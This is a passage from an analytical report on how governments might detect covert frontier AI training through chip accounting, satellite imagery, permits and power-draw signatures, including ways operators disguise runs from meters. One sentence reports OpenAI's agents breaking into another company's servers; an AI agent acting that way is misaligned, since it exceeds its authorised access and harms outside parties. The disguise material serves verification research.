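Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason at length, which made extra post-training far more valuable. As an illustration, a developer that once needed $200 million of pretraining to reach a certain performance could now reach it with $20 million, while still spending only $2 million on post-training.

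GPT-5 therefore probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it, yet outperformed it at coding and many other tasks. A government that ranked the two by compute would have worried more about GPT-4.5, the weaker model. A government that waited for a new pretraining run might not have seen the improvement coming either. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built several flagship models on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of gains.

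By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining, two such increases would bring the two stages level, so growth at that rate cannot last long. The few published figures vary enormously:

- DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025).
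- Cursor, which makes coding software, used more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than for pretraining the model underneath. The source is Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an agency's blog post, so the claim needs caution.
- The developers of a small model for Indian languages recorded about 53,000 chip-hours in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026). About two-thirds went to further pretraining and a third to training on worked examples. Reinforcement learning took just over 1%.

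Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that data on the growth of reinforcement learning are limited. OpenAI and its closest competitors do not appear to have published how compute was split between training stages for their 2026 models.

Reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of the time than of the operations, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task, and generating text uses the chips less fully than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume no more than 20% of peak speed. If a fifth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example goes to reinforcement learning, and each chip performs 10^14 useful operations a second during that stage, pretraining and reinforcement learning would each take 116 days on 100,000 chips. A small amount of reinforcement learning can finish quickly. R1-Zero's used 100,000 chip-hours, which would take an hour if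 a developer could spread the work evenly over 100,000 chips.

The developer may be able to forecast the run's final performance long before it ends, but an outsider who can measure only heat and electricity cannot. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes a run of 100,000 chip-hours whose final performance closely matched a forecast made from its early stages.

### Experiments, internal use and release

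Final training runs account for a small part of a developer's research computing. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, compared with 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Much of the rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computing operations than of spending.

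Epoch AI estimates, in its survey of chip users, that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and inference. If final training runs still took a tenth of the research half, they used only about a twentieth of the company's computing. Someone who could observe all of OpenAI's data centres would then mostly see work other than the training of its next model.

A project that copies proven methods might need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle it. If the idea is right, a lagging state could begin its most important run after less preliminary activity than an outsider would expect from OpenAI's record.

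Developers can use a model internally before they announce it, and Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the announcement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for every workday of human labour. Because the agents' work is inference, automated research could continue for months in a building that appears to be running a chatbot.

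Outsiders can be unsure which stage a training run is in even when the developer talks about it. In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was training what he hoped would be the best model in the world at its site in Abilene, Texas. The web page *GPT 6* identified this model as GPT-6. Other observers thought he meant GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026), and that the work at Abilene was reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

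Outsiders cannot test the model until it is released. By then the weights exist and may be in several places, and the owner of a secret project may never release anything.

### Why power reveals the hardware better than the work

A data centre's peak power draw depends mainly on how many chips it contains and how efficient they are, so an outsider who can estimate the peak can estimate the installed hardware. It is harder to identify what work the chips are doing, because an owner who has spent billions on them tries to keep them busy and usually starts another job when one stops.

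On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models, the company's most capable, fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculates that the increase made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that the total fell by about 2%, so an outsider who saw only the total would hardly have noticed the change.

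These figures count assigned chips rather than electricity, and they cover only reinforcement learning. A complete stop would be easier to see. OpenAI briefly shut down part of its training system on 20 July, after its agents broke into another company's servers, and its reinforcement learning dropped sharply. Customers were still using its models, so the total electricity use of its data centres would have fallen by less.

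Both the work done at a site and the company using it can change. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. A site can get a new tenant without any change to the building or its peak load.

Total energy use sets an upper limit on how much computation a site can have done. At the efficiency in the earlier example, a site that has used 100 GWh cannot have completed more than about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. That would rule out a finished run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, provided the outsider is right about the type of chip. A site that has used 450 GWh could have completed the run, or it could have only answered customers' questions. Finer patterns in the power draw might help distinguish the two, though Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be difficult if a well-resourced state is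 trying to avoid detection.

### Why the earliest signs are the easiest to see

Construction is easy to see because it is large, slow and outdoors. Observers can infer little about intent from it because the choices that make a project dangerous come later, mostly concern software and data, and leave few physical traces.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing probably goes to something other than frontier AI. A new site full of AI chips is therefore more likely to serve another purpose than to train a frontier model, and it is even less likely to house a secret and dangerous project.

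Even the early signs may be faint if the developer spreads the work across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, and they think tracking chips is more promising than looking for secret data centres. Twenty such sites would have as many chips as the single site in the example, and none would stand out by its size.

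A late sign can be much more informative than an early one. Suppose a country has 20 large data centres and a government knows that one of them houses a secret project. All 20 were built in the same way, so satellite images of the construction leave the probability for each at 5%. Then an informant reports that staff at one site are testing a remarkably capable unreleased model. If the government would receive such a report for 30% of real projects and, by mistake, for 1% of harmless sites, the probability for that site rises to 61%. That is about twice the 30% break-even point for an attack in the earlier example. But there is a 70% chance that the real project would produce no report, and the lack of a report lowers a site's probability only from 5% to 3.6%.

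## Finding the data centre before training begins

The example of 20 data centres assumed that the government had a complete list of them. The search usually starts with chips, because few companies make AI chips and their accounts show roughly how many exist. Investigators can then use permits, power lines and satellite images to find particular buildings, and informants sometimes know what the images don't show.

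### Counting the chips

Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips by combining manufacturers' disclosures, analysts' research and press reports of large purchases (Epoch AI, *FAQ*). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses these estimates to examine how much hardware could escape a treaty limiting frontier AI. It reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to specific companies. The share is that high because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

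That leaves 4.5 million chips. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of them to buyers in China as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller cloud companies, other businesses, government-backed projects and research laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too. About a million chips would then remain unaccounted for, and they take this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site. (They write of chips, but the unit is probably H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Changelog* equates a million H100-equivalents with about 5% of the total.)

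A million H100-equivalents is ten times what the 145-day run in the earlier example needed, so the limit is not very reassuring. It also isn't firm, because ownership records don't show where a chip is or what it is doing. A state could fill a secret building with chips whose owner is well known. The records are vaguest about China, where an American government would most want detail.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the country's AI computing capacity. Manufacturers presumably recorded most of these chips as sales to companies outside China.

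Investigators look for missing chips by comparing records that ought to agree. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China. Trade statistics contain a similar gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Gaps like these suggest that a lot of hardware has gone somewhere unexpected, but they don't show where it is.

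### From a lead to a building

Epoch AI's researchers start with company announcements, news reports and social media posts to find a data centre's address. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how they found a group of Amazon buildings in Mississippi. They read in a newspaper report that Amazon was building in the state, and learned that some of the sites were in Madison County. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

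Permits can make the search much shorter. Data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators. The application often states the number and power of the generators, and it may include blueprints and the owner's name. Grid operators and electricity companies also publish plans for large new connections.

Permits can be out of date or incomplete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Memphis site, but aerial photographs showed 35 there by April 2025. Many countries publish far fewer documents than the United States, and a government that wanted to keep a project secret would be unlikely to put its permits online.

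Satellite images don't depend on the owner's cooperation. From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or factory, but modern AI sites usually combine three features that those buildings lack: large cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. The cooling units also allow an estimate of how much computing equipment is inside, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that the owner has to remove:

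computing power in MW = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / overhead.

At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit gave almost exactly the same figure. Some of that capacity removes heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies, so an estimate of the power available for computing must allow for this overhead. Dividing the power available for computing by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips.

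The method is less accurate elsewhere. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when it estimates 100 MW, the true value is usually between 70 and 140 MW. The time needed for a given run would be uncertain by the same factor. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled equipment for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips.

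Human sources can reveal a project before there is anything to photograph. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg about a data centre of roughly 1 GW at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, which would run on Huawei chips for the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says the site could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, more than a year after the leak. The leak also identified the intended user and the chip maker, which satellite images could not have shown. But DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, and an outsider can't easily tell an accurate leak from a rumour.

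### How small a site outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 MW, if the owner isn't trying to hide them. The chance of finding a site falls sharply below that size.

Cooling equipment could reveal a 10 MW site. The site would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but would need cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning.

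Electricity records have the same problem. A utility would notice a customer that drew 10 MW day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do that too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which they think is probably an undercount. A foreign government would also have to get the utility's help or steal the records.

Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW threshold on a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Since the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the classifier's true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their threshold depends on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able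 to find smaller sites.

Recognising a data centre is easier than finding one in a whole country. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings, of which 50 are data centres, and a classifier recognises all 50 but also flags 1% of the others by mistake. Only one in 21 of the roughly 1,050 flagged buildings would be a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often Clymer's classifier wrongly flags other buildings. They recommend using satellites as a first filter, followed by other evidence. The Federation of American Scientists, however, considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. It is writing about public images, which can be old or expensive, so a government with its own satellites should do better.

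Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 145-day run in the earlier example would take almost four years on 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a site near the bottom of the range could not complete such a run in a useful time by itself.

That protection may not last. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, as Epoch AI estimates, in two years the smaller site could match the result of that run in about 160 days. Chips are also becoming more efficient, and because the threshold is a limit on heat, more efficient chips provide more computing capacity within it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese site that needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, so 10 MW there would support about 4,800 H100-equivalents.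 At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, 10 MW would support about 23,000.

### How complete the public catalogue is

Epoch AI's public catalogue gives some idea of what a small organisation can achieve without spies. In late November 2026, it listed 96 AI data centres with 15.1 GW of computing power between them. The largest by power was the Amazon site that Anthropic uses in Indiana, at 1,037 MW. The largest by computing capacity was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

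As of 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier figure of 15%. The increase shows how much a determined search can add, but half or more of the world's capacity may still be missing.

Probably very little of the capacity missing from Epoch AI's catalogue is secret. The catalogue prioritises the largest sites, covers the United States best and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing capacity. A government that suspects a particular building can therefore infer little from its absence from the catalogue.

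### When construction is more visible than operation

An underwater data centre is an extreme case of a site that would be hard to see once running. Microsoft kept a steel capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander has commercial capsules off Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model in such capsules without getting caught.

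Satellites probably couldn't spot such a site in operation. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 150 to 200 MW, and in most open coastal waters its waste heat would warm the surface by less than the natural variation in temperature. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But wind farms and ships' generators hum at similar frequencies, and the microphones would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters.

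Building the site would be much harder to hide. It would take about 75 to 100 capsules, each more powerful than any that independent observers have confirmed in use. Building them requires skills similar to those for full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can build, and the shipyards are large and well known. Each site would also need a power cable to the shore. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle such power cables. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help identify a ship that has stopped doing so.

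Maintenance would create further signs. While training one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions grew in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one roughly every half hour. Many would not need a person on site, but fixing some common faults involves unplugging or cleaning parts by hand. An underwater site would need either a lot of spare equipment or regular visits by ships.

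Teague and colleagues think a state wanting a secret data centre would more likely choose a site on land, where construction and repairs are easier. Their study is still useful for timing, because it suggests a government should look for unusual sites while they are under construction and keep old images. If a cable was in place before anyone started watching, or if the work looked like an ordinary commercial project, the government would have missed the most informative period.

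### Several smaller sites

The small sites that Scher and Thiergart warn about would each be hard to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such sites to leave fewer public traces because they employ fewer people. But when there are several sites, a government has more chances to find at least one. Suppose it has a 95% chance of finding one site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a 50% chance of finding each of ten sites with 10,000. If the chances are independent, it will almost certainly find at least one of the ten and find five on average, but it has only about a one in 1,000 chance of finding them all.

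This matters more for an attack than for a diplomatic protest, which might need only one site. A government that attacked the five sites it had found would leave half the computing capacity intact, so the chance of stopping the project (s) would fall even after a fairly successful search. The government might also fail to recognise that the five sites belonged to one project. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, but notes that they may not be networked together. Satellite images would not settle whether sites in different provinces were networked.

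Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips makes sense here because the developer still has to obtain the same total number. A government that cannot account for 100,000 chips has reason to keep looking even if it finds no single large building. However, Koopmanschap and Barten note that training methods that need less communication between chips also make consumer hardware more practical, and their accounting leaves out that hardware.

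### How much warning construction gives

Outsiders had 20 months of warning before the first building at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, started running. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and by February 2025 images showed the building structurally complete. In June 2025 Epoch AI judged that it was running, partly because blurred colours on the cooling towers indicated that some of the fans were turning.

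The first building held about 19,000 H100-equivalents, which would have taken about 25 months to complete the example run. The site reached 81,000 in August 2026, almost three years after the land clearing, and could then have completed the run in about six months. A government that used the first building's opening as its deadline would have been more than a year early.

The early signs were also ambiguous. Workers cleared three zones at Horinger at the same time, but only two later got the amount of cooling that suggests AI work, and no one could have told from the bare ground in 2023 which zone would be the exception. The clearest physical sign of AI hardware appears near the end of construction, perhaps only a few months before the chips start running.

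Observation is a better guide to a data centre's progress than its owner's timetable. In October 2024, Khazna announced that a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished that month and that the steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. A rival that believed the original announcement could have rushed its decision about whether to intervene, when it had another year to decide.

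Some evidence is available only during construction. Before the roof goes on, images of the foundations may show how the owner plans to arrange the rows of chips, which helps outsiders estimate the site's eventual capacity. This evidence is not available when a project takes over an existing data centre.

### Why a site does not reveal its purpose

Google's Omaha site is about as well documented as outsiders can expect. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and names its chip types, but lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, only as a "speculative" user. Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its products and cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity, often under secret arrangements, so knowing who owns a data centre may not reveal which developer is using it.

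A treaty would make the discovery of a site much more informative. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that states have agreed to declare their large concentrations of AI chips, in which case an undeclared site breaks the agreement whatever it is running. Without such a treaty, states have no general duty to tell their rivals about new data centres, so finding one may raise the probability of a dangerous project only slightly. If that probability were 5%, as it was for each of the 20 sites before the informant's report, an attack would be worth −25 in the first example. States also have time to watch a site under construction, since a run cannot finish there before the chips are installed.

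A data centre's unusual design can be better evidence of intent than its size. Teague and colleagues argue that an underwater site for frontier training would make economic sense only if the owner mainly wanted to hide it. Finding an underwater site would strongly suggest that the owner had something to hide, though it might be a military system unrelated to frontier training.

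## Telling training from other work by its power draw

The second-by-second pattern of a site's power draw may reveal more about what its chips are doing than other signals do, because training on many chips at once makes the draw rise and fall in a rhythm that most other work lacks. Satellite images and total electricity use cannot show what the chips are doing.

### Why training has a rhythm

In most large training runs, each chip works through its own share of the data, and then all the chips exchange results so they can make the same adjustment to the weights. In this method, called synchronous training, no chip can start the next step until the slowest has finished. Power draw is high while the chips compute and usually falls while they exchange results. Since tens of thousands of chips do this together, the whole site's draw rises and falls with them.

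Ko and Zhu (2025) modelled this cycle to study its effect on the grid in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. In their model, the cycle repeats about once a second. Computing takes up 55–80% of each cycle, and power falls by around 30% for the rest. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing such swings, describes much deeper ones, in which a large cluster may shed 80–95% of its load within a fraction of a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a swing of about 67 MW for 100,000 H100s, roughly half of what such a site draws in the earlier example.

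"About once a second" is only a rough guide. The same paper cites measured swings that repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review paper that has not been peer-reviewed, reports a case from Dominion, an electricity company that serves Virginia's data centres. A year of grid measurements showed a cycle that repeated about every 2.5 seconds (0.40 hertz), which analysts had first mistaken for a stability problem.

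Inference draws power less regularly than training. Customers send requests at unpredictable times, and the software adds and removes requests at every step, so the workload keeps changing. Power may fluctuate a lot, but not at regular intervals.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a data centre's electricity supply could detect the rhythm of a training run. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. A single training run took 90% of the AI load, and eight smaller training jobs shared the rest. In the comparison case, inference replaced the main run.

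The rhythm of a real training run's power draw drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so a simple test for a fixed frequency often misses it. In the simulation, one such test detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 59% when the rhythm wandered by about 0.1 Hz.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. Their tracker cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In each frame it measures the strength of every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, and it then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

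score = (total contrast along the path − number of frequency steps) / 36.

Contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a frequency's strength to the median strength in that frame, and each step is 1/16 Hz. The step penalty lets the path follow a slow drift but makes jumps between random peaks less likely. The alarm threshold is the score that only 1% of recordings without the main training run exceed.

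With that threshold, the tracker caught every undisguised run whose rhythm wandered by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested. It needed a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second was just as damaging, because the highs and lows of a one-second cycle cancel out. (A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second.)

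### Disguised runs

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways an operator might disguise a run. The tracker still caught at least 95% of five-minute windows in 43 of the 46 settings they tried. The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of windows, but a test that combined the windows caught 44% of runs disguised this way within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

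The disguise also made training less efficient. In trials on a small language model with 30 million weights, the most effective version needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after careful tuning. Another version needed 267% more, and within six hours the combined test detected every run that used it. If the 145-day run in the earlier example needed 93% more compute, it would take about 280 days, giving a rival more than four extra months to find it by other means.

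That estimate is uncertain because frontier models are much larger than the one in the trials, and a determined operator might find a cheaper disguise. A site may also be training a model even if this test doesn't flag it. Of 200 runs with the most effective disguise, 25 produced so little evidence that the test would not have flagged them however long it ran.

### How repeated tests produce false alarms

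A 1% false-alarm rate sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute windows. A harmless site would therefore produce about

288 × 0.01 ≈ 2.9 false alarms a day.

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.99^288, or about 94%. In the earlier example of a country with 20 data centres, one houses a secret project. If we assume for now that the other 19 train no models, a government that treated any single alarm as proof would wrongly accuse about 18 of them on the first day.

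Counting alarms over a day works much better. A harmless site would reach ten only about 0.1% of the time. An undisguised run would trigger an alarm in nearly all of the day's 288 windows, and a disguised run that triggered one in 10% of windows would produce about 29. But in the simulation, a few disguised runs triggered alarms in 2% of windows or fewer, or at most six a day, which is too few to distinguish them from a harmless site.

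The combined test that Kimpson and colleagues used measures how unusual each window is by comparing it with 5,000 windows from simulated sites without the main run. It calculates p, roughly the share of those windows that score at least as high, then multiplies a running total by 1/(2√p) and raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000. A typical window, with p = 0.5, reduces the total to 71% of its previous value, while one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by five. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 multiplies the total by about 35, so two in a row are enough, and an obvious run could trigger an alarm within ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days at harmless sites, the test raised three false alarms.

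At a real site, errors in different windows may not be independent. A harmless job with a regular cycle could run all day and cause a false alarm in window after window, and the combined test would count each one as new evidence. A government would need to set the threshold using recordings from that site, made when the site was known not to be training.

### Other loads with a rhythm, and training without one

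The tracker detects a regular cycle, which loads other than training can also have. Kimpson and colleagues tested five loads that were not real training, including a repetitive calculation unrelated to AI and a stream of evenly spaced inference requests. The verifier used more elaborate classifiers for this test, and each classifier labelled at least 97% of the recordings of these loads as training. Large batches of inference, such as those a company might run overnight to evaluate a model, could have a similar cycle.

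Hardware also produces its own cycles in power draw. On a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, the power-management system caused a cycle between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz, a range that includes the frequency Dominion recorded. At a large site, these controllers should not run in step, so the shared rhythm of training should dominate, but no measurements support this prediction.

Some training may fall outside the tracker's range. It searched for cycles lasting 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, whereas *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives one to ten seconds for a training step. The tracker could search for slower cycles, but it would need longer frames.

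The study did not test reinforcement learning, which is a bigger gap. The model's attempts at a task differ in length, so power draw probably rises and falls more slowly and less regularly. A power meter might therefore miss both reinforcement learning and automated research, although a rival might fear these most.

All the facility-level results come from a simulation. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements but could not check it against data from a whole facility, because owners keep that data private. Kimpson and colleagues had to invent the inference model and have not compared it with real recordings. Researchers also disagree on the basic shape of the cycle. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a spike in power when the chips exchange results, whereas Ko and Zhu describe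 a dip. The tracker could follow either, but the disagreement suggests that little public data exists.

Rules meant to protect the grid may weaken the signal at both harmless and dangerous sites. Cheerla reports that the American utility Southern Company limits swings in power draw to 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 Hz. The main component of the swing calculated for 100,000 H100s is about 25 MW, so an owner would have to cut it by 60% to comply. In the simulation, halving the signal at the training frequency lowered detection by at most two percentage points, but removing nearly all of it lowered detection to about half. If equipment at a site flattened the load completely, inspectors would need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

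### Measuring at the chip

Measurements closer to the chips avoid some of these problems, and three studies from 2026 used real hardware.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on AI models it had not seen. Its most useful signal was a brief dip in power at the end of a training step, when the weights are adjusted. They also tested ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28–69%. The disguise that was hardest to detect cut the detection rate to 48–88%, but adding a rule to check for the dip raised it to at least 98%.

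*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the chips' built-in sensors. These give only one reading a second, but they report memory use, temperature and clock speed as well as power. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate across nine types of Nvidia chip. But the operator's own software reads the sensors and could report false values, so inspectors would need tamper-resistant hardware, which does not yet exist.

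In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the operator declares what a chip will run, the inspector records the chip's supply current while it does that work, and a monitor later flags anything that looks different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds.

| Study | Where it measures | Readings per second | Evidence | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise |
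|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | The site's supply | 2 or more | Simulated facility | At least 96% of windows caught | 27% of windows caught; 87% of runs within a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cables of one chip | 10 million | 1,610 recordings on one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught; at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors inside the chip | 1 | 1,404 runs on nine chip types | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
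| Kimpson | Power cables of one chip | About 200,000 | 23.4 hours on one H200 | 100% of windows caught | At least 99.9% of windows caught |

The last row looks best partly because the task was narrow. Kimpson used one small model, and the disguises did not adapt to the monitor. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. Even at that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared, and the cause might be a harmless software change.

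The method also depends on the initial recordings. If they are wrong, the monitor can miss training without any sign of failure, so inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made and regularly test the monitor on known training runs.

### What a distant observer can learn

A foreign government without access to the site can observe much less. Satellites that return every few days cannot follow a cycle that lasts a second or two. Intercepted communications would not help much either, because the traffic distinctive of training stays on the site's internal network, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

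The local electricity company is much better placed to measure a site's power draw. Its routine control system typically takes one reading a second, which is too slow for the tracker, but many grids also have instruments that record 30 or 60 times a second. Dominion found its 0.40 Hz cycle with such instruments. A foreign government would still need the company's records, and a site that generated its own power might not appear in them.

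*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) examines how the slow power swings of training can excite natural oscillations in a power system, which instruments far from the site might pick up. Such instruments can already detect the sudden loss of a large load, according to Cheerla. Recognising one training run among all the other disturbances on a national grid would be much harder, and none of these studies attempts it.

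Grid data might also answer a question that satellite images cannot, which is whether several sites belong to one project. If chips at different sites train one model in step, the sites' power should rise and fall together. Chaudhary and colleagues measure this with an index that, in the simplest case, equals

(1 + (N − 1) × r) / N,

where N is the number of sites and r is the average correlation between them. For three sites, the index is 0.33 if they vary independently and 0.8 if r is 0.7. One reading a second is enough because the method looks for shared episodes of 10 to 30 seconds. But they tested it only on a simulated grid with three AI sites, and it would again require the grid operator's data.

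A government would learn little about hidden work from total energy use alone. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much the energy used per operation varies on A100s. In the worst case, someone metering power use could not rule out hidden computation equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in its declared number format. They demonstrated a case in which hidden computation equal to 0.41 times that capacity went unnoticed.

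### A meter as part of an inspection

Power measurement is better suited to verifying an agreement than to spying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes it among several checks that states could use together. If an agreement banned large training runs at a site, a training rhythm in its power draw would be a good reason to inspect the site.

Without an agreement, the same rhythm is weak evidence of danger, because many companies train models. Suppose five of the 20 data centres are training something, and one of the five has the secret project. A perfect detector would raise the probability for each of the five from 5% to only 20%, below the 30% at which an attack broke even in the earlier example. It would also rule out the other 15, but only if the project was in a stage the detector could recognise.

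A meter already in place could still make a short wait worthwhile. In the first attack example, acting at once was worth 10. Suppose the government waits one day for a test that catches 87% of real projects, and that half of all harmless sites also train models and set off the alarm. The attack's chance of success would stay at about 0.8, and a 145-day run would have only about a 0.7% chance of finishing that day. Waiting would be worth

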